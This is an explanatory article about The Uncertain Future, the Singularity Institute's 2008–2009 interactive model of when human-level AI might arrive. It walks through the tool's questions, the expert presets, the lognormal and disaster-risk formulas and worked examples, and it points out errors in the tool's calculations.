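# The Uncertain Future: the Singularity Institute's interactive model of when human-level AI might arrive

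## What The Uncertain Future was and why it was built

The Uncertain Future was a free website for estimating when human-level artificial intelligence might arrive. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built it in 2008 and 2009. Visitors answered about ten questions, on topics ranging from the price of computing power to the risk of nuclear war, and a small program in the browser (a Java applet) turned their answers into graphs covering 2010 to 2070. The graphs showed what each visitor's answers, taken together, implied about when human-level AI might arrive, not the institute's own forecast.

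The Uncertain Future's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divided the questionnaire into four parts. Visitors first estimated the probability that human-level AI is possible in principle. The second part asked how long AI would take under "business as usual", which excluded catastrophes and any brain-boosting method that would greatly speed up research. The last two parts considered how a nuclear war or other disaster might interrupt the work, and how researchers with enhanced brains might speed it up. The site's *Uncertain Future Math* lists the five graphs that visitors got back, which showed the probability of AI made by copying the brain, AI of any kind, a major disaster, AI of any kind with enhanced researchers at work, and a "disruption", meaning either AI or a disaster.

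The Uncertain Future counts human-level AI as a disruption, alongside nuclear war. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. The first is that the model follows history only until human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070 ends the run, so "business as usual" by definition excludes human-level AI. The second is that the developers believed human-level AI would transform the world, for better or worse. Programmers could copy such a mind with all its learning intact, and I. J. Good had written of an "intelligence explosion" in which minds design smarter minds, which then design even smarter ones. The model doesn't include these effects in its calculation, so its graphs don't show whether the arrival of AI goes well.

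The FAQ defines *human-level AI* as a system about as good as a person at solving problems, acting on its own initiative and reaching goals in the real world. It need not be conscious or have a sense of humour, and it may be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. It must be non-biological, which rules out living neurons wired together in a vat.

Within that class the developers distinguished two routes. *Neuromorphic AI* is a software model of the human brain with enough detail to reproduce general intelligence. Its programmers copy features of neurobiology and need not understand how the result works. (Engineers now use the word differently, for computer chips with brain-like circuitry.) How much detail would be enough was unknown. Simulating every neuron and synapse might require a computer a billion times faster than the best of the day, or existing hardware might be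 enough. *Non-neuromorphic AI* is any human-level AI whose designers work from a theory of intelligence and do not copy the brain's architecture. The developers acknowledged that some designs might fall between the two, but expected the first human-level AI to reflect mostly one approach or the other, since programmers tend to favor one.

### People and dates

*The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011), which announced the release of the code, says the project began in early 2008 with funding from the Singularity Institute. The code's README file, the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, dates the main development to summer 2008. It credits Bryan Bishop, Michael Blume and five people who later wrote a conference paper about the tool: Anna Salamon, Steve Rayhawk, Rolf Nelson, Thomas McCabe and Michael Anissimov. These credits may have been written years after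 the work, since a catalogue entry for the repository, Ecosyste.ms' *Uncertain Future*, gives its creation date as April 2012.

Work continued the following year. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues' *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009) introduced the tool to an academic audience at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Bellaterra, Spain, on 2 to 4 July 2009. The institute housed a group of visiting fellows that summer. In a comment on Salamon's recruiting post, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009), one of them, a software developer from Sweden, later recalled continuing the project during a five-week stay. The post still listed editing and publicising the site among the current projects. The institute announced the release on 12 December 2009. The front page described the site as a beta.

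### The case against trend lines and stories

Rayhawk and colleagues built The Uncertain Future because forecasters had done serious work on single pieces of the problem, such as the cost of computing power or the economic effect of robots, but hardly anyone had tried to combine the pieces in one model with explicit uncertainty. This mattered because several analysts had argued that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving this century, and that its impact would be at least comparable to that of human language or the industrial revolution. Anyone who gives a non-negligible probability to both claims being true, even without accepting either, has a reason to want the best available tools for relating present policy to possible outcomes.

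They argued that the usual forecasting tools suit this subject badly. Trend extrapolation fails when circumstances differ from those of the period the data cover. According to the FAQ, Moore's law had held from 1965 to 2007, with the number of transistors on an inexpensive chip doubling about every two years. No war destroyed the chip factories in those years, and extending the trend means assuming that none will. Over several decades, many such conditions can change, and they can interact.

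A detailed scenario can allow for new circumstances, but it covers only one of a very large number of possible combinations of them. According to the paper, the best-known futurists present only one scenario. Its example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gives specific timelines for AI without assigning them probabilities. Writing more scenarios would not fully solve the problem, because even experts are overconfident in stories they can easily picture. The paper cites a 1983 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone.

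The Uncertain Future's front page parodies futurism with a story in which a man called John Smith invents a certain widget in 2038 and uses it to build human-level AI. The story cannot be more probable than the bare statement that somebody, somehow, builds human-level AI in 2038, because if Smith succeeds, somebody has. But the detail makes it vivid, and some readers will find it easier to believe. Suppose that AI has a 2% chance of arriving in 2038, that if it does there is a one-in-ten chance that a widget of this sort made it possible, and that there is a further one-in-ten chance that Smith was the inventor. The story then has a probability of 0.02%. The other 1.98% falls into the paper's "everything else" category, and on this argument policymakers are blindsided because they neglect it.

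Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay on the technological singularity is among the paper's references, had already made this complaint. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge 2005), he warned a computing audience against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He recommended working out a variety of credible scenarios, but admitted that even these would not cover all possible surprises. The Uncertain Future was an attempt to cover that full range numerically.

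### Breaking the question into pieces

Users stated their beliefs about each component separately, such as how long Moore's law would continue, how much computation a model of the brain would take, and how likely a nuclear war was. For most components they entered a *probability distribution*, a curve that spreads a total of 100% over the possible values. Someone who thought Moore's law would most likely end in 2030 still had to state how likely that was, and so had to give some probability to other years.

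Rayhawk and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imaginary user, Bob, who knows little about nuclear risk. Bob finds a list of experts' views next to the entry box. He can defer to their consensus and save his own judgement for questions he knows enough about to disagree with the experts. If Bob and another user, Jane, disagree about AI, they can compare their entries to find the source of the disagreement. They might agree on everything except how much computing power a brain model needs, a question that evidence could help answer.

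Splitting the question also lets users check their own estimates. If a user's direct guess about AI differs wildly from the figure that the pieces produce, at least one of the two is wrong. Perhaps the user combined the pieces badly when guessing, in which case the tool should improve the estimate. But the guess may draw on information that none of the pieces contains, and the developers grant in The Uncertain Future's FAQ that it is then less obvious which figure to trust. They also warn there of anchoring, the tendency of a recently seen number to influence a guess, and tell users that anyone who starts from the default values will probably adjust too little. Bob's shortcut raises the same problem, because a list of experts' numbers beside the entry box must also influence people who mean to think for themselves.

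According to the paper, the "mainline" scenario holds only a minority of the total probability for many users. The paper doesn't say how many, but simple arithmetic makes the claim plausible. Suppose Jane has a story with three steps and gives each step a 70% chance. If the steps are *independent*, meaning that learning how one turned out would not change her estimate of the others, the whole story has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, even though she thinks each step is likely. With six such steps, the probability falls to about 12%. The mainline scenario's share therefore depends partly on how many steps the designers divided the question into.

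It also depends on the steps being independent. If Jane's three steps either all succeeded or all failed, her mainline would keep the full 70%. The developers knew that real uncertainties overlap in this way. For example, if a working copy of the brain had to include every individual neuron, it would need both more hardware and more neuroscience. The tool still treated the two as independent, and *A5 Math*, the site's long explanation of its first graph, calls the resulting model "highly simplified".

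The project was meant both to forecast and to teach. Its forecasts would use experts' impressions to produce a distribution over scenarios. To teach, it let users enter their own beliefs and see what followed, which Rayhawk and colleagues describe as "the Socratic method meets modern probabilistic reasoning". The website was mainly for teaching. The paper contains no expert-based forecast or probability that AI will arrive by a particular year.

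Its larger ambitions for forecasting rested on *continuous-time Bayesian networks*, which Nodelman, Shelton and Koller define in *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2013). The variables in such a network can change value at any moment. How soon a variable changes, and to what, depends on its current value and those of the variables whose arrows point to it in a diagram. For example, a switch marked "research halted" could slow the rate at which "AI exists" changes from no to yes. Rayhawk and colleagues hoped that forecasters would adopt this formalism as a common language, adding variables and historical data module by module, and that an extension with decision points would include trend curves and policy choices as special cases. They conceded that computational methods and professional experience were still limited. The early trial they put online had a fixed structure, so users could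 change only the numbers.

### Betting odds and the lognormal curve

Human-level AI has no track record from which to calculate a frequency, so The Uncertain Future's FAQ explains its probability in terms of betting odds, meaning how much a person would risk losing to gain a given amount. People can make such judgements without statistics. For example, pedestrians have no statistics on falling anvils, but they look left and right for cars and not up for anvils because they judge cars to be more probable.

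The FAQ also cites "Dutch book" theorems, which show that odds that break the rules of probability can lead people to make self-defeating choices. For example, someone who gives 60% to AI arriving by 2050 and 60% to its not arriving by then would pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, exactly one of which pays a dollar, and so would lose 20 cents whatever happened. The theorems concern only consistency, so a visitor with consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong about AI. The 2011 announcement overstated what the method could deliver when it referred to "rigorous, scientific forecasts".

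The developers thought overconfidence was the main danger and advised users to widen their distributions. They worried little about estimates that were too cautious. A person who gives something a 5% probability expects to lower that estimate to nearly zero about 19 times out of 20 after learning enough. Having to raise an estimate from one in a million to 5% would be far more alarming.

To read the graphs, a visitor also had to understand *cumulative probability*, the chance that an event has happened by a given year, as opposed to in that year. A cumulative probability curve can rise or stay level but never fall. *A5 Math* illustrates the idea with gods who roll dice continually as history runs, until the dice come up "yes". For each year, the graph shows the share of all possible runs of history in which the event has already happened.

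Most of the input distributions were *lognormal*, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. With an ordinary bell curve a person's uncertainty is so many units more or less; with a lognormal it is a factor by which to multiply or divide. The curve needs a zero point, below which it treats values as impossible, and for questions about years the developers chose 1950. Take a visitor whose middle estimate for some breakthrough is 2030, or 80 years after the zero point, and whose uncertainty is a factor of 1.25. Dividing 80 by 1.25 gives 64 years, or 2014; multiplying gives 100 years, or 2050. About two-thirds of the probability lies between those dates, and it stretches further on the late side than on the early one. The cumulative probability by year *t* is

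Φ( [ln(*t* − 1950) − ln 80] / ln 1.25 ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point. The result is 50% for 2030, 84% for 2050 and about 97% for 2070. The chance that the breakthrough comes in 2050 itself is only about 1%.

The developers defended this choice by noting that the lognormal has a single hump and that its probabilities shrink towards the edges, but not too quickly. It suits uncertainty over orders of magnitude, such as a guess about computing power that could be wrong a thousandfold. Multiplying many independent factors also tends to produce a lognormal, because adding many independent terms tends to produce a bell curve. In many real data sets the logarithms are spread roughly evenly, and someone who starts from such a spread and then gains some rough information about the logarithm arrives at something like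 a lognormal. The developers told users who wanted to shape their curves freely that the model had to stay tractable, and that a best guess and a degree of uncertainty were easy to understand.

These reasons apply better to computing power than to dates. A waiting time can be a product of factors, such as the amount of work divided by the speed of working, but only if it is measured from when the work began. According to *A5 Math*, serious AI work began in roughly 1950. The site also counted from 1950 for the year in which neuroscience would know enough to copy a brain, although people had been studying the brain for much longer. Starting from the wrong year makes little difference, at least near the middle of the curve. If the visitor in the example kept 2014 and 2030 but counted from 1900, the late end of the range would move from 2050 to 2048.

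## Estimating when AI arrives if nothing interrupts research

Visitors answered six questions before the tool factored in disasters or enhanced researchers. The tool used the first five answers to draw graph A5, which shows the probability that somebody has built neuromorphic AI, a working copy of the brain in software, by each year. The sixth question covered human-level AI built in any other way, and the tool combined that answer with A5 to draw A6, which shows the probability of AI of either kind.

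Rayhawk and colleagues describe a point-and-click interface in which users shaped each distribution by eye. Many of the experts' views listed beside the entry boxes had a button that loaded matching numbers. In its README, the Singularity Institute advertises these as "sample projections from experts", but almost none of the quoted passages contains a probability. The developers took a quotation, wrote down what they thought it implied and chose numbers to fit. In the caption that appeared after a click, they more accurately called the numbers "our interpretation" of the expert's distribution.

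### Q1: whether human-level AI is possible

In Q1, visitors gave a single percentage for how likely it is that any type of non-biological human-level AI, including a simulated brain, is possible in principle. They were to ignore whether anyone would build it.

Four buttons each loaded a preset value. The button for the physicist Stephen Hawking loaded 90%, on the grounds that if complicated molecules can make humans intelligent, equally complicated circuits can do the same for computers. The button for the philosopher John Searle loaded 5%. Another, for Michael Denton, William Dembski and others who denied that the brain is a computer, loaded 1%, as did the button for the physicist Roger Penrose, who traced consciousness and creativity to quantum effects in the brain.

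The Searle setting is doubtful because Searle's 1980 paper argues that running a program is never sufficient for thinking, while the tool defines human-level AI only by what a system can do. Someone could accept the whole argument and still enter 95%. Penrose's view is more relevant, since it covers creativity as well as consciousness. But The Uncertain Future's FAQ counts quantum computers as non-biological machines, so quantum effects in the brain would rule out AI only if no machine could reproduce them.

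### Q2 to Q4: computing power and money

The next three questions concerned hardware. Q2 asked when Moore's law would level off, and displayed past data on the graph. The year a visitor chose determined how much computing power a dollar would eventually buy. The developers assumed this amount had doubled about every eighteen months since at least 1960. At that rate, ten more years of growth would multiply it by about 100, so a visitor unsure of the stopping year by a decade either way would be unsure of the final amount by a factor of about 100 either way.

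Pat Gelsinger, then a senior vice president at Intel, predicted in 2008 that the trend would continue through 2029. Gordon Moore said in 2005 that chips would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years. Ray Kurzweil argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, and the developers inferred from this that costs would keep falling exponentially for at least a century. Ilkka Tuomi held a fourth view, that weak demand for faster chips would flatten the curve, but the model had no button for it.

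Each button loaded three numbers, for the low, middle and high points of the distribution. The middle values were about 9.0 for Moore, 11.7 for Gelsinger and 16.1 for Kurzweil. They appear to be base-10 logarithms of the operations per second that a dollar will eventually buy. If so, the Kurzweil setting is oddly modest. Its middle value implies about 24,000 times as much computing per dollar as Gelsinger's, which takes only 22 years of doubling every eighteen months. Starting from 2029, growth would end in about 2051, well short of a century.

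For Q3, visitors estimated how much computing power a simulation of the human brain would need, "perhaps at an abstract level". They were to answer as though neuromorphic AI were definitely possible, because Q1 had already dealt with that doubt. The two buttons differed enormously:

- "Kurzweil" loaded 10^14.5 operations per second, with a spread (standard deviation) of one order of magnitude. This figure came from estimates of what it would take to match the functions of the auditory cortex and cerebellum, scaled up to the whole brain. The ten fastest supercomputers of 2008 were already about that powerful.
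- "Bostrom" loaded 10^19.3, with a spread of three orders of magnitude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described Blue Brain, a project by IBM and a Swiss institute to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in fine detail. Running the whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, some 10,000 times more than the best machine of 2008 could manage.

The middle values differ by a factor of about 63,000. Much of this gap comes from the level of detail, since Kurzweil's number is for reproducing what brain regions do, while Bostrom's is for reproducing how individual neurons do it. Bostrom gives the computation needed for one project's method and doesn't claim that intelligence requires that much. The wide spread partly compensates for this by leaving some probability for simulations that need far less computation.

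Q4 was about the budget of the best-funded neuromorphic project. Its help page, *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI*, cites the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, who thought attempts to simulate the brain were "bound to fail". From this, the developers inferred that the leading project would probably have no more than $10 million to spend on computers, but not much less, since Blue Brain had already received funding on that scale.

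### Q5: knowledge of the brain

A project with a fast enough computer would still need to know what to run on it. In Q5, users estimated when neuroscientists would understand the brain well enough to create neuromorphic AI under business as usual. They answered with a lognormal distribution over years, counted from 1950.

Converting the buttons' values back to dates confirms that they loaded the base-10 logarithm of the number of years. The button for Henry Markram, the leader of Blue Brain, loaded 1.832, and 10^1.832 is 68 years, which gives 2018 when counted from 1950. That matches Markram's belief in 2008 that a complete model of the human brain was ten years away or less. Kurzweil's button gives 2029, the date in *The Singularity Is Near*. A third button, based on a 2007 simulation of half a mouse brain at a tenth of its natural speed, gives 2030. The last button drew on the neurobiologist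 Steven Rose, who suspected that the brain also computes at scales above and below its neurons and synapses. The developers took this to mean that nobody would ever get the software right, but a lognormal distribution cannot represent "never", so the button loaded a middle date of 2266.

Markram expected to model the brain by then if computing speeds kept growing and energy efficiency improved. So his forecast was at least partly about hardware, which Q2 and Q3 already covered.

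All four settings were also very narrow. Kurzweil's put about two-thirds of the probability between 2022 and 2037. By 2070, the Markram, Kurzweil and mouse-brain settings each gave a probability above 99%, while the Rose setting gave less than one in ten million. Visitors who relied on the buttons therefore got extreme probabilities, even though the site's developers warned them against overconfidence.

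### How the tool calculated A5

*How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, the plain-language explanation of the first graph, gives three conditions for neuromorphic AI. It must be possible in principle, there must be enough hardware, and there must be enough knowledge to program it. If all three hold, "someone will build" it. The tool multiplied the three probabilities for each year:

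A5 = P × H × K,

where P is the answer to Q1, H is the chance that the best-funded project can afford enough hardware by that year, and K is the chance that neuroscience knows enough by then. P is the same in every year. H and K rise with time, and their product is the chance that both conditions have been met, provided that they are independent.

In the model, the AI exists as soon as the last condition is met, although a project might need years to turn adequate knowledge and hardware into a working system. The model also excludes the possibility that every qualified project declines to try. A5 is too early in these respects, but a visitor could compensate by entering a later date for Q5.

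P and K came straight from the visitor's answers, but H took more work. According to *A5 Math*, it depends on the computing power that a dollar buys (C), the money available (M) and the computing power required (R). The project has enough hardware if C × M is at least R, or equivalently if

C > R / M.

The right-hand side is a threshold of efficiency. Once a dollar buys more computing power than this, the project can afford its brain simulation.

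R and M are both uncertain, and both have lognormal distributions, so it is easier to work with logarithms. Division turns into subtraction: the logarithm of the threshold is log R − log M. Its middle value is the middle value of log R minus that of log M. The uncertainties do not subtract, because a mistake about the money and a mistake about the brain can each push the threshold up or down. For independent quantities the variances, which are the squares of the spreads, add. If C is known, the result is

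H = Φ( [log C − (*r* − *m*)] / √(*s*² + *u*²) ),

where *r* and *s* are the middle value and spread of log R, *m* and *u* are those of log M, and Φ is again the share of a bell curve to the left of a point.

The tool also treated C as uncertain. In it, computing power per dollar approached a ceiling gradually, rather than growing exponentially and then stopping abruptly in the year given for Q2. Because the visitor was unsure of that year, the ceiling was uncertain too. A bell curve for the stopping year gives a lognormal distribution for the ceiling, because each added year of growth multiplies the result by a constant factor. For the years before the curve flattened, the developers used a more complicated distribution.

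### An example for 2070

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the developers. Suppose it is certain that a dollar will buy 10^11 operations per second in 2070, a figure between the Moore and Gelsinger ceilings. The leading project has a middle budget of $1 billion (10^9 dollars), with a spread of 0.5, or a factor of about three either way. The visitor puts the chance that AI is possible at 90% and the chance of sufficient brain knowledge by 2070 at 60%. None of the Q5 buttons gives such an intermediate figure, but a visitor could get roughly 60% by entering a date in the late 2050s with an uncertainty factor of 1.4.

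With Kurzweil's estimate for Q3, the middle threshold is 10^(14.5 − 9), or 10^5.5 operations per second per dollar. Hardware is 5.5 orders of magnitude better than that, so a brain simulation would cost around $3,000. The combined spread is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 orders of magnitude, which puts hardware almost five spreads past the threshold. H is therefore practically 100%, and A5 is 0.9 × 1 × 0.6, or 0.54.

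With Bostrom's estimate the middle threshold is 10^10.3, and hardware is only 0.7 orders of magnitude better. The combined spread is √(3² + 0.5²), about 3.04, so

H = Φ(0.7 / 3.04) ≈ 0.59,

and A5 is 0.9 × 0.59 × 0.6, or about 0.32. The middle cost is about $200 million, comfortably within the budget. But with a spread of three orders of magnitude, the simulation could easily cost $200 billion, and that possibility is why H is so far below 100%.

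How much the other hardware answers matter depends on which of these estimates the visitor chooses. If the budget falls from $1 billion to the $10 million that the developers inferred from Sejnowski, A5 falls from 0.32 to 0.18 under Bostrom's estimate but stays at 0.54 under Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's estimate leaves such a wide margin that H would be about 88% even with the smaller budget and Moore's low ceiling. A visitor who agrees with Kurzweil about the brain can therefore nearly ignore Q2 and Q4 when looking at 2070, and would do better to concentrate on Q1 and Q5.

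The model also treats the budget as one unknown number, drawn once and held constant from 2010 to 2070. Computing power per dollar is the only part of the hardware calculation that improves. A project that came close to success might attract far more money, but the model can't represent this. In the Bostrom case, a tenfold larger budget in 2070 would raise H from 0.59 to 0.71 and A5 from 0.32 to 0.38. Visitors could enter the budget they expected in 2070, but the tool would then apply it to 2010 as well and make AI look too likely in the early years. The computing power required is also constant, so the model leaves out the possibility that programmers find a way to run the same brain with less of it.

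### Q6: AI that does not copy the brain

Q6 asked when somebody would build non-neuromorphic AI, again assuming business as usual. Visitors gave a single lognormal distribution instead of separate estimates for hardware, money and knowledge, and for this route the tool added nothing to their direct guess.

Six buttons offered settings. The table converts these settings into dates and gives the probability of non-neuromorphic AI by 2070, calculated with the formula in *A6 Math*, the long explanation of the second graph.

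| Source of the setting | Middle year | Uncertainty (factor) | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, on brain-scale hardware | 2020 | 1.12 | 91% |
| Hans Moravec, on intelligent robots | 2040 | 1.12 | 99% |
| Nick Bostrom | 2050 | 1.58 | 52% |
| Jeff Hawkins | 2050 | 1.26 | 77% |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 2098 | 1.26 | 18% |
| John McCarthy | 2150 | 1.58 | 13% |

Two of the settings are based on the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* he predicted fully intelligent robots before 2050, although the caption for that button wrongly credited the setting to McCarthy. His other setting uses an estimate that the brain's capacity is about 10^14 operations per second. This helps predict when computers could match the brain's capacity, but not when anyone would know how to program them. Hawkins, who wrote *On Intelligence*, thought that building AI from the brain's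 general principles would be easier than copying every detail. Others made the same point by noting that engineers built an aeroplane before they could build an artificial bird.

For the last two rows, the developers had to supply much of the estimate themselves, because neither John McCarthy nor Douglas Hofstadter had named a middle year. McCarthy, a computer scientist, said that human-level AI needed fundamental conceptual advances and might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take that long. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, was glad that there was a "very very long" way to go. Yet Hofstadter's setting gives a higher probability of AI by 2070 than McCarthy's does. A different reading of McCarthy's remark could easily reverse the order.

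Moravec's hardware-based setting gives 91%, lower than his other figure of 99%, even though the hardware-based setting's middle date is twenty years earlier. This happens because the lognormal curve starts in 1950, but *A6 Math* adds up the probability only from 2010 and discards the rest. The discarded part is about 9% for the hardware-based Moravec setting. For Bostrom's wide curve it is 13%, so the formula gives 52% by 2070 where the full curve would give 65%. AI had not arrived by 2010, so it was right to rule out the earlier dates, but the remaining probabilities should then have been scaled up to total 100%. That would have given Bostrom's setting about 60% by 2070.

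The boundary between Q3 and Q6 was also unclear. The instructions for Q6 included AI made by "reverse-engineering the brain at some broad level", while Q3 allowed for a brain simulation at an abstract level. Kurzweil's low figure for Q3 came from this kind of functional reverse-engineering. A visitor who expected AI to arrive that way might reasonably have counted it under both questions.

### Combining the two routes

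If N is the probability that non-neuromorphic AI exists by a given year, then

A6 = A5 + N − A5 × N.

Adding A5 and N would double-count the cases in which both kinds of AI exist, so the last term subtracts them once. That term is the product of A5 and N because the model treats the two routes as independent. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the chances that each route has failed and subtracting the result from 100%.

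In the 2070 example, McCarthy's setting makes N about 0.13 (0.135 without the cut-off at 2010). With Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, A6 is 0.54 + 0.13 − 0.07, or about 0.60. With Bostrom's, it is 0.32 + 0.13 − 0.04, or about 0.41. The second route adds more with Bostrom's estimate because the first route is more likely to fail.

### Whether Q1 limits all AI

Q1 covered every type of non-biological AI, and The Uncertain Future's FAQ told visitors that their answer should include any doubt that human-level AI is possible. The model assumes that whether AI is possible never changes, so if it is impossible, neither route should ever succeed.

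The formula in *A6 Math* does not account for this. Q1 enters it only through A5, and nothing reduces N. The instructions for Q6 don't tell visitors to allow for impossibility themselves. If a visitor loads Searle's 5% for Q1 and otherwise keeps the example's numbers with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, A5 falls to 0.03. The formula still gives AI of some kind a 16% chance by 2070 with McCarthy's setting for Q6, and 53% with Bostrom's, even though the visitor gave only a 5% chance that such a thing is possible at all.

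The remedy would be to treat both routes as conditional on AI being possible, and to apply Q1 once to the combination:

A6 = P × (H × K + N − H × K × N).

The sceptical visitor would then get about 3% with McCarthy's setting. The result for the visitor who entered 90% would fall only slightly, from 60% to 59%. Sceptics who noticed the problem could also get a consistent answer from the original formula by moving their Q6 dates far into the future.

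The published formula clearly contains the error, but the applet's code may have applied Q1 to the second route even though the documentation doesn't mention it. If the code followed the formula, the error most affected the results of visitors who accepted the sceptics' settings. Three of the four buttons on Q1 loaded 5% or less.

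## Adding disasters and faster research

Graph A6 was based on an assumption of business as usual, which did not apply to the rest of the questionnaire. The answers to Q7 and Q8, on disasters, produced graph A8. Q9 was about ways of enhancing human intelligence, which could make AI arrive sooner, and graph A9 was A6 adjusted for this effect. The final graph, A10, combined A8 and A9.

### Q7 and Q8: disasters that stop research

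Q7 concerned a nuclear war severe enough to set back progress towards human-level AI by decades or centuries. Q8 covered every other disaster with that effect, such as runaway climate change, an engineered plague, economic collapse or a world government that restricts technology. For each question, visitors drew one distribution for the yearly risk in 2010 and another for 2070. Someone who expected nuclear weapons to spread could enter a higher risk for 2070, and someone who expected stronger global institutions could enter a lower one. The tool filled in the years between with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the middle estimate changed by the same percentage every year.

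One button for Q7 loaded a setting based on an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who put the chance of nuclear war between major powers at 1% a year. Hellman had found no other annual estimates in the literature, so the developers made the curve wide. Its middle value is 1%, with a 5% chance that the true figure is below about 0.2% and a 5% chance that it is above 5%. These numbers are the same for 2010 and 2070.

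A visitor who enters such a range doesn't mean that the danger jumps between 0.2% and 5% from one year to the next. The world has some level of danger, and the visitor doesn't know what it is. The developers represented this with a quantity that *A8 Math*, the long explanation of the graph, calls the world's "disaster-proneness". It is a single random draw, *Z*, from a standard bell curve, with a middle value of 0 and a spread of 1. A draw of 0 means that the world is exactly as dangerous as the visitor's middle estimate in every year, and a draw of 1 means that it is one spread more dangerous in every year. The rate of disasters in year *T* is

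*R*(*T*) = exp( *μ*(*T*) + *σ*(*T*) × *Z* ),

where *μ* and *σ* are the middle value and spread of the natural logarithm of the rate.

If disasters strike at a rate *R* and independently of one another, the chance of getting through a year without one is e^(−*R*). The chance of getting through many years is the product of the yearly chances, so the rates add up in the exponent:

Chance of at least one disaster by year *T* = 1 − exp( −total of *R* from 2010 to *T* ).

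The model stops at the first nuclear war, so it doesn't matter that one war would change the likelihood of the next. The last step is to average the result over all possible values of *Z*, weighting each value by the bell curve.

### Hellman's setting to 2070

The buttons loaded base-10 logarithms, so Hellman's 1% appears as −2. The spread is about 0.43 in those units, or 0.98 in natural logarithms. At the middle rate, sixty years at 0.01 a year add up to 0.6, so the chance of at least one war is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. The chance is about 11% at the safe end of the range (0.2% a year) and 95% at the dangerous end (5% a year). Averaged over all possible rates, it is about 48%.

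Drawing the level of danger once for the whole period makes the sixty-year chance much lower. If the tool had drawn a new level each year, the occasional very dangerous years would have affected every run of history, and the chance would have been about 62%. With a single draw, the dangerous years fall mostly in the same runs, and because a run can end only once, fewer runs end.

The single draw also means that a world's survival is evidence that its risk is low. Under Hellman's setting, the chance of war by 2040 is about 32%. A world that reaches 2040 without a war is probably among the safer ones, so its chance of war in the next thirty years is only about 24%, even though the visitor entered the same risk for 2070 as for 2010. This is a sensible way to treat an unknown but stable danger, but it is less suitable for one that depends on who governs the nuclear powers, since that risk could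 be low in one decade and high in the next.

### The other disaster settings

The second button for Q7 came from a survey by the American senator Richard Lugar. Q8 had four buttons, each based on a different person's work. According to the developers, the astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds of human extinction this century. Richard Heinberg expected a peak in oil production to end technological development. Nick Bostrom argued that people may underestimate the risk of disasters that kill all observers, because nobody is left to learn from them. Chris Nelson had compiled a history of failed predictions that the world would end. The table gives the middle rates that each button loaded and the resulting chance of disaster by 2070, calculated with the formulas above.

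| Setting | Question | Yearly rate, 2010 | Yearly rate, 2070 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Q7 | 1% | 1% | 48% |
| Lugar | Q7 | 0.75% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Heinberg | Q8 | 2% | 0.5% | 51% |
| Rees | Q8 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 29% |
| Bostrom | Q8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 23% |
| Nelson | Q8 | 0.002% | 0.002% | under 1% |

In Bostrom's row, the wide distribution of possible rates greatly raises the chance of disaster. At the middle rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of disaster by 2070 is only 11%. But the setting allows for rates from 0.01% to almost 4%, and the high rates raise the average chance far more than the low rates lower it. The same effect adds only three percentage points for Hellman's setting, because the range is narrower and the chance of war is already high.

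Most of these numbers rest on a generous reading of the source. Hellman's 1% is for any nuclear war between major powers, and some such wars might not set AI back by decades. Many of Lugar's experts put the risk of a nuclear terrorist attack at 1% to 5% a year. If terrorism were the only route to a research-halting war, the button's 0.75% would mean that between one in seven and three in four attacks led to one. Rees's even odds seem to have been divided by a hundred to get 0.5% a year, but that rate gives only a 39% chance over a century. A 50% chance requires about 0.7% a year. Rees's figure also includes nuclear causes, so a visitor who loaded it alongside Hellman's probably counted some nuclear risk twice.

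The help text for Q8 also contained an arithmetic error. The philosopher John Leslie argued that we are unlikely to be among the first tiny fraction of humans ever born, which suggests that a catastrophe will limit the population before too long. The developers cited an estimate, based on this argument, of a 0.4% to 0.8% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and converted it to "0.67% - 1.3% per decade". Over six decades, that rate would give about 4% to 8%, ten times the original estimate.

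### Combining the disasters in A8

The tool combined nuclear and other disasters with the formula that it used for the two kinds of AI:

A8 = *W* + *D* − *W* × *D*,

where *W* is the chance of a nuclear war by a given year and *D* is the chance of another disaster. In the worked example for 2070, let the visitor choose Hellman's setting for war and enter a 10% chance of any other disaster. That is equivalent to a constant rate of slightly under 0.2% a year. A8 is then 0.48 + 0.10 − 0.05, or about 0.54 before rounding.

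Each kind of disaster has its own disaster-proneness, and the tool treats the two as independent. But a world with weak institutions would probably be worse at preventing both wars and plagues. If the two risks were correlated, the disasters would overlap more often and A8 would be lower. The model also rules out AI after any disaster, even though a war in 2015 that set research back by thirty years would still leave 25 years in which somebody might build it.

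### Q9: breeding better researchers

Q9 dealt mainly with *iterated embryo selection*, a proposed way of carrying out several generations of human breeding in a laboratory. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing the technique in its current form in 2009. The Uncertain Future's FAQ explains how it would work:

1. Technicians collect embryonic stem cells from at least four donors, and perhaps hundreds, who between them carry the desired genetic variants.
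2. They coax the cells into becoming sperm and eggs.
3. They fertilise the eggs in the laboratory.
4. They read the relevant genes of each fertilised egg.
5. They keep the eggs with the most desired variants, turn those into new sperm and eggs, and repeat the process.

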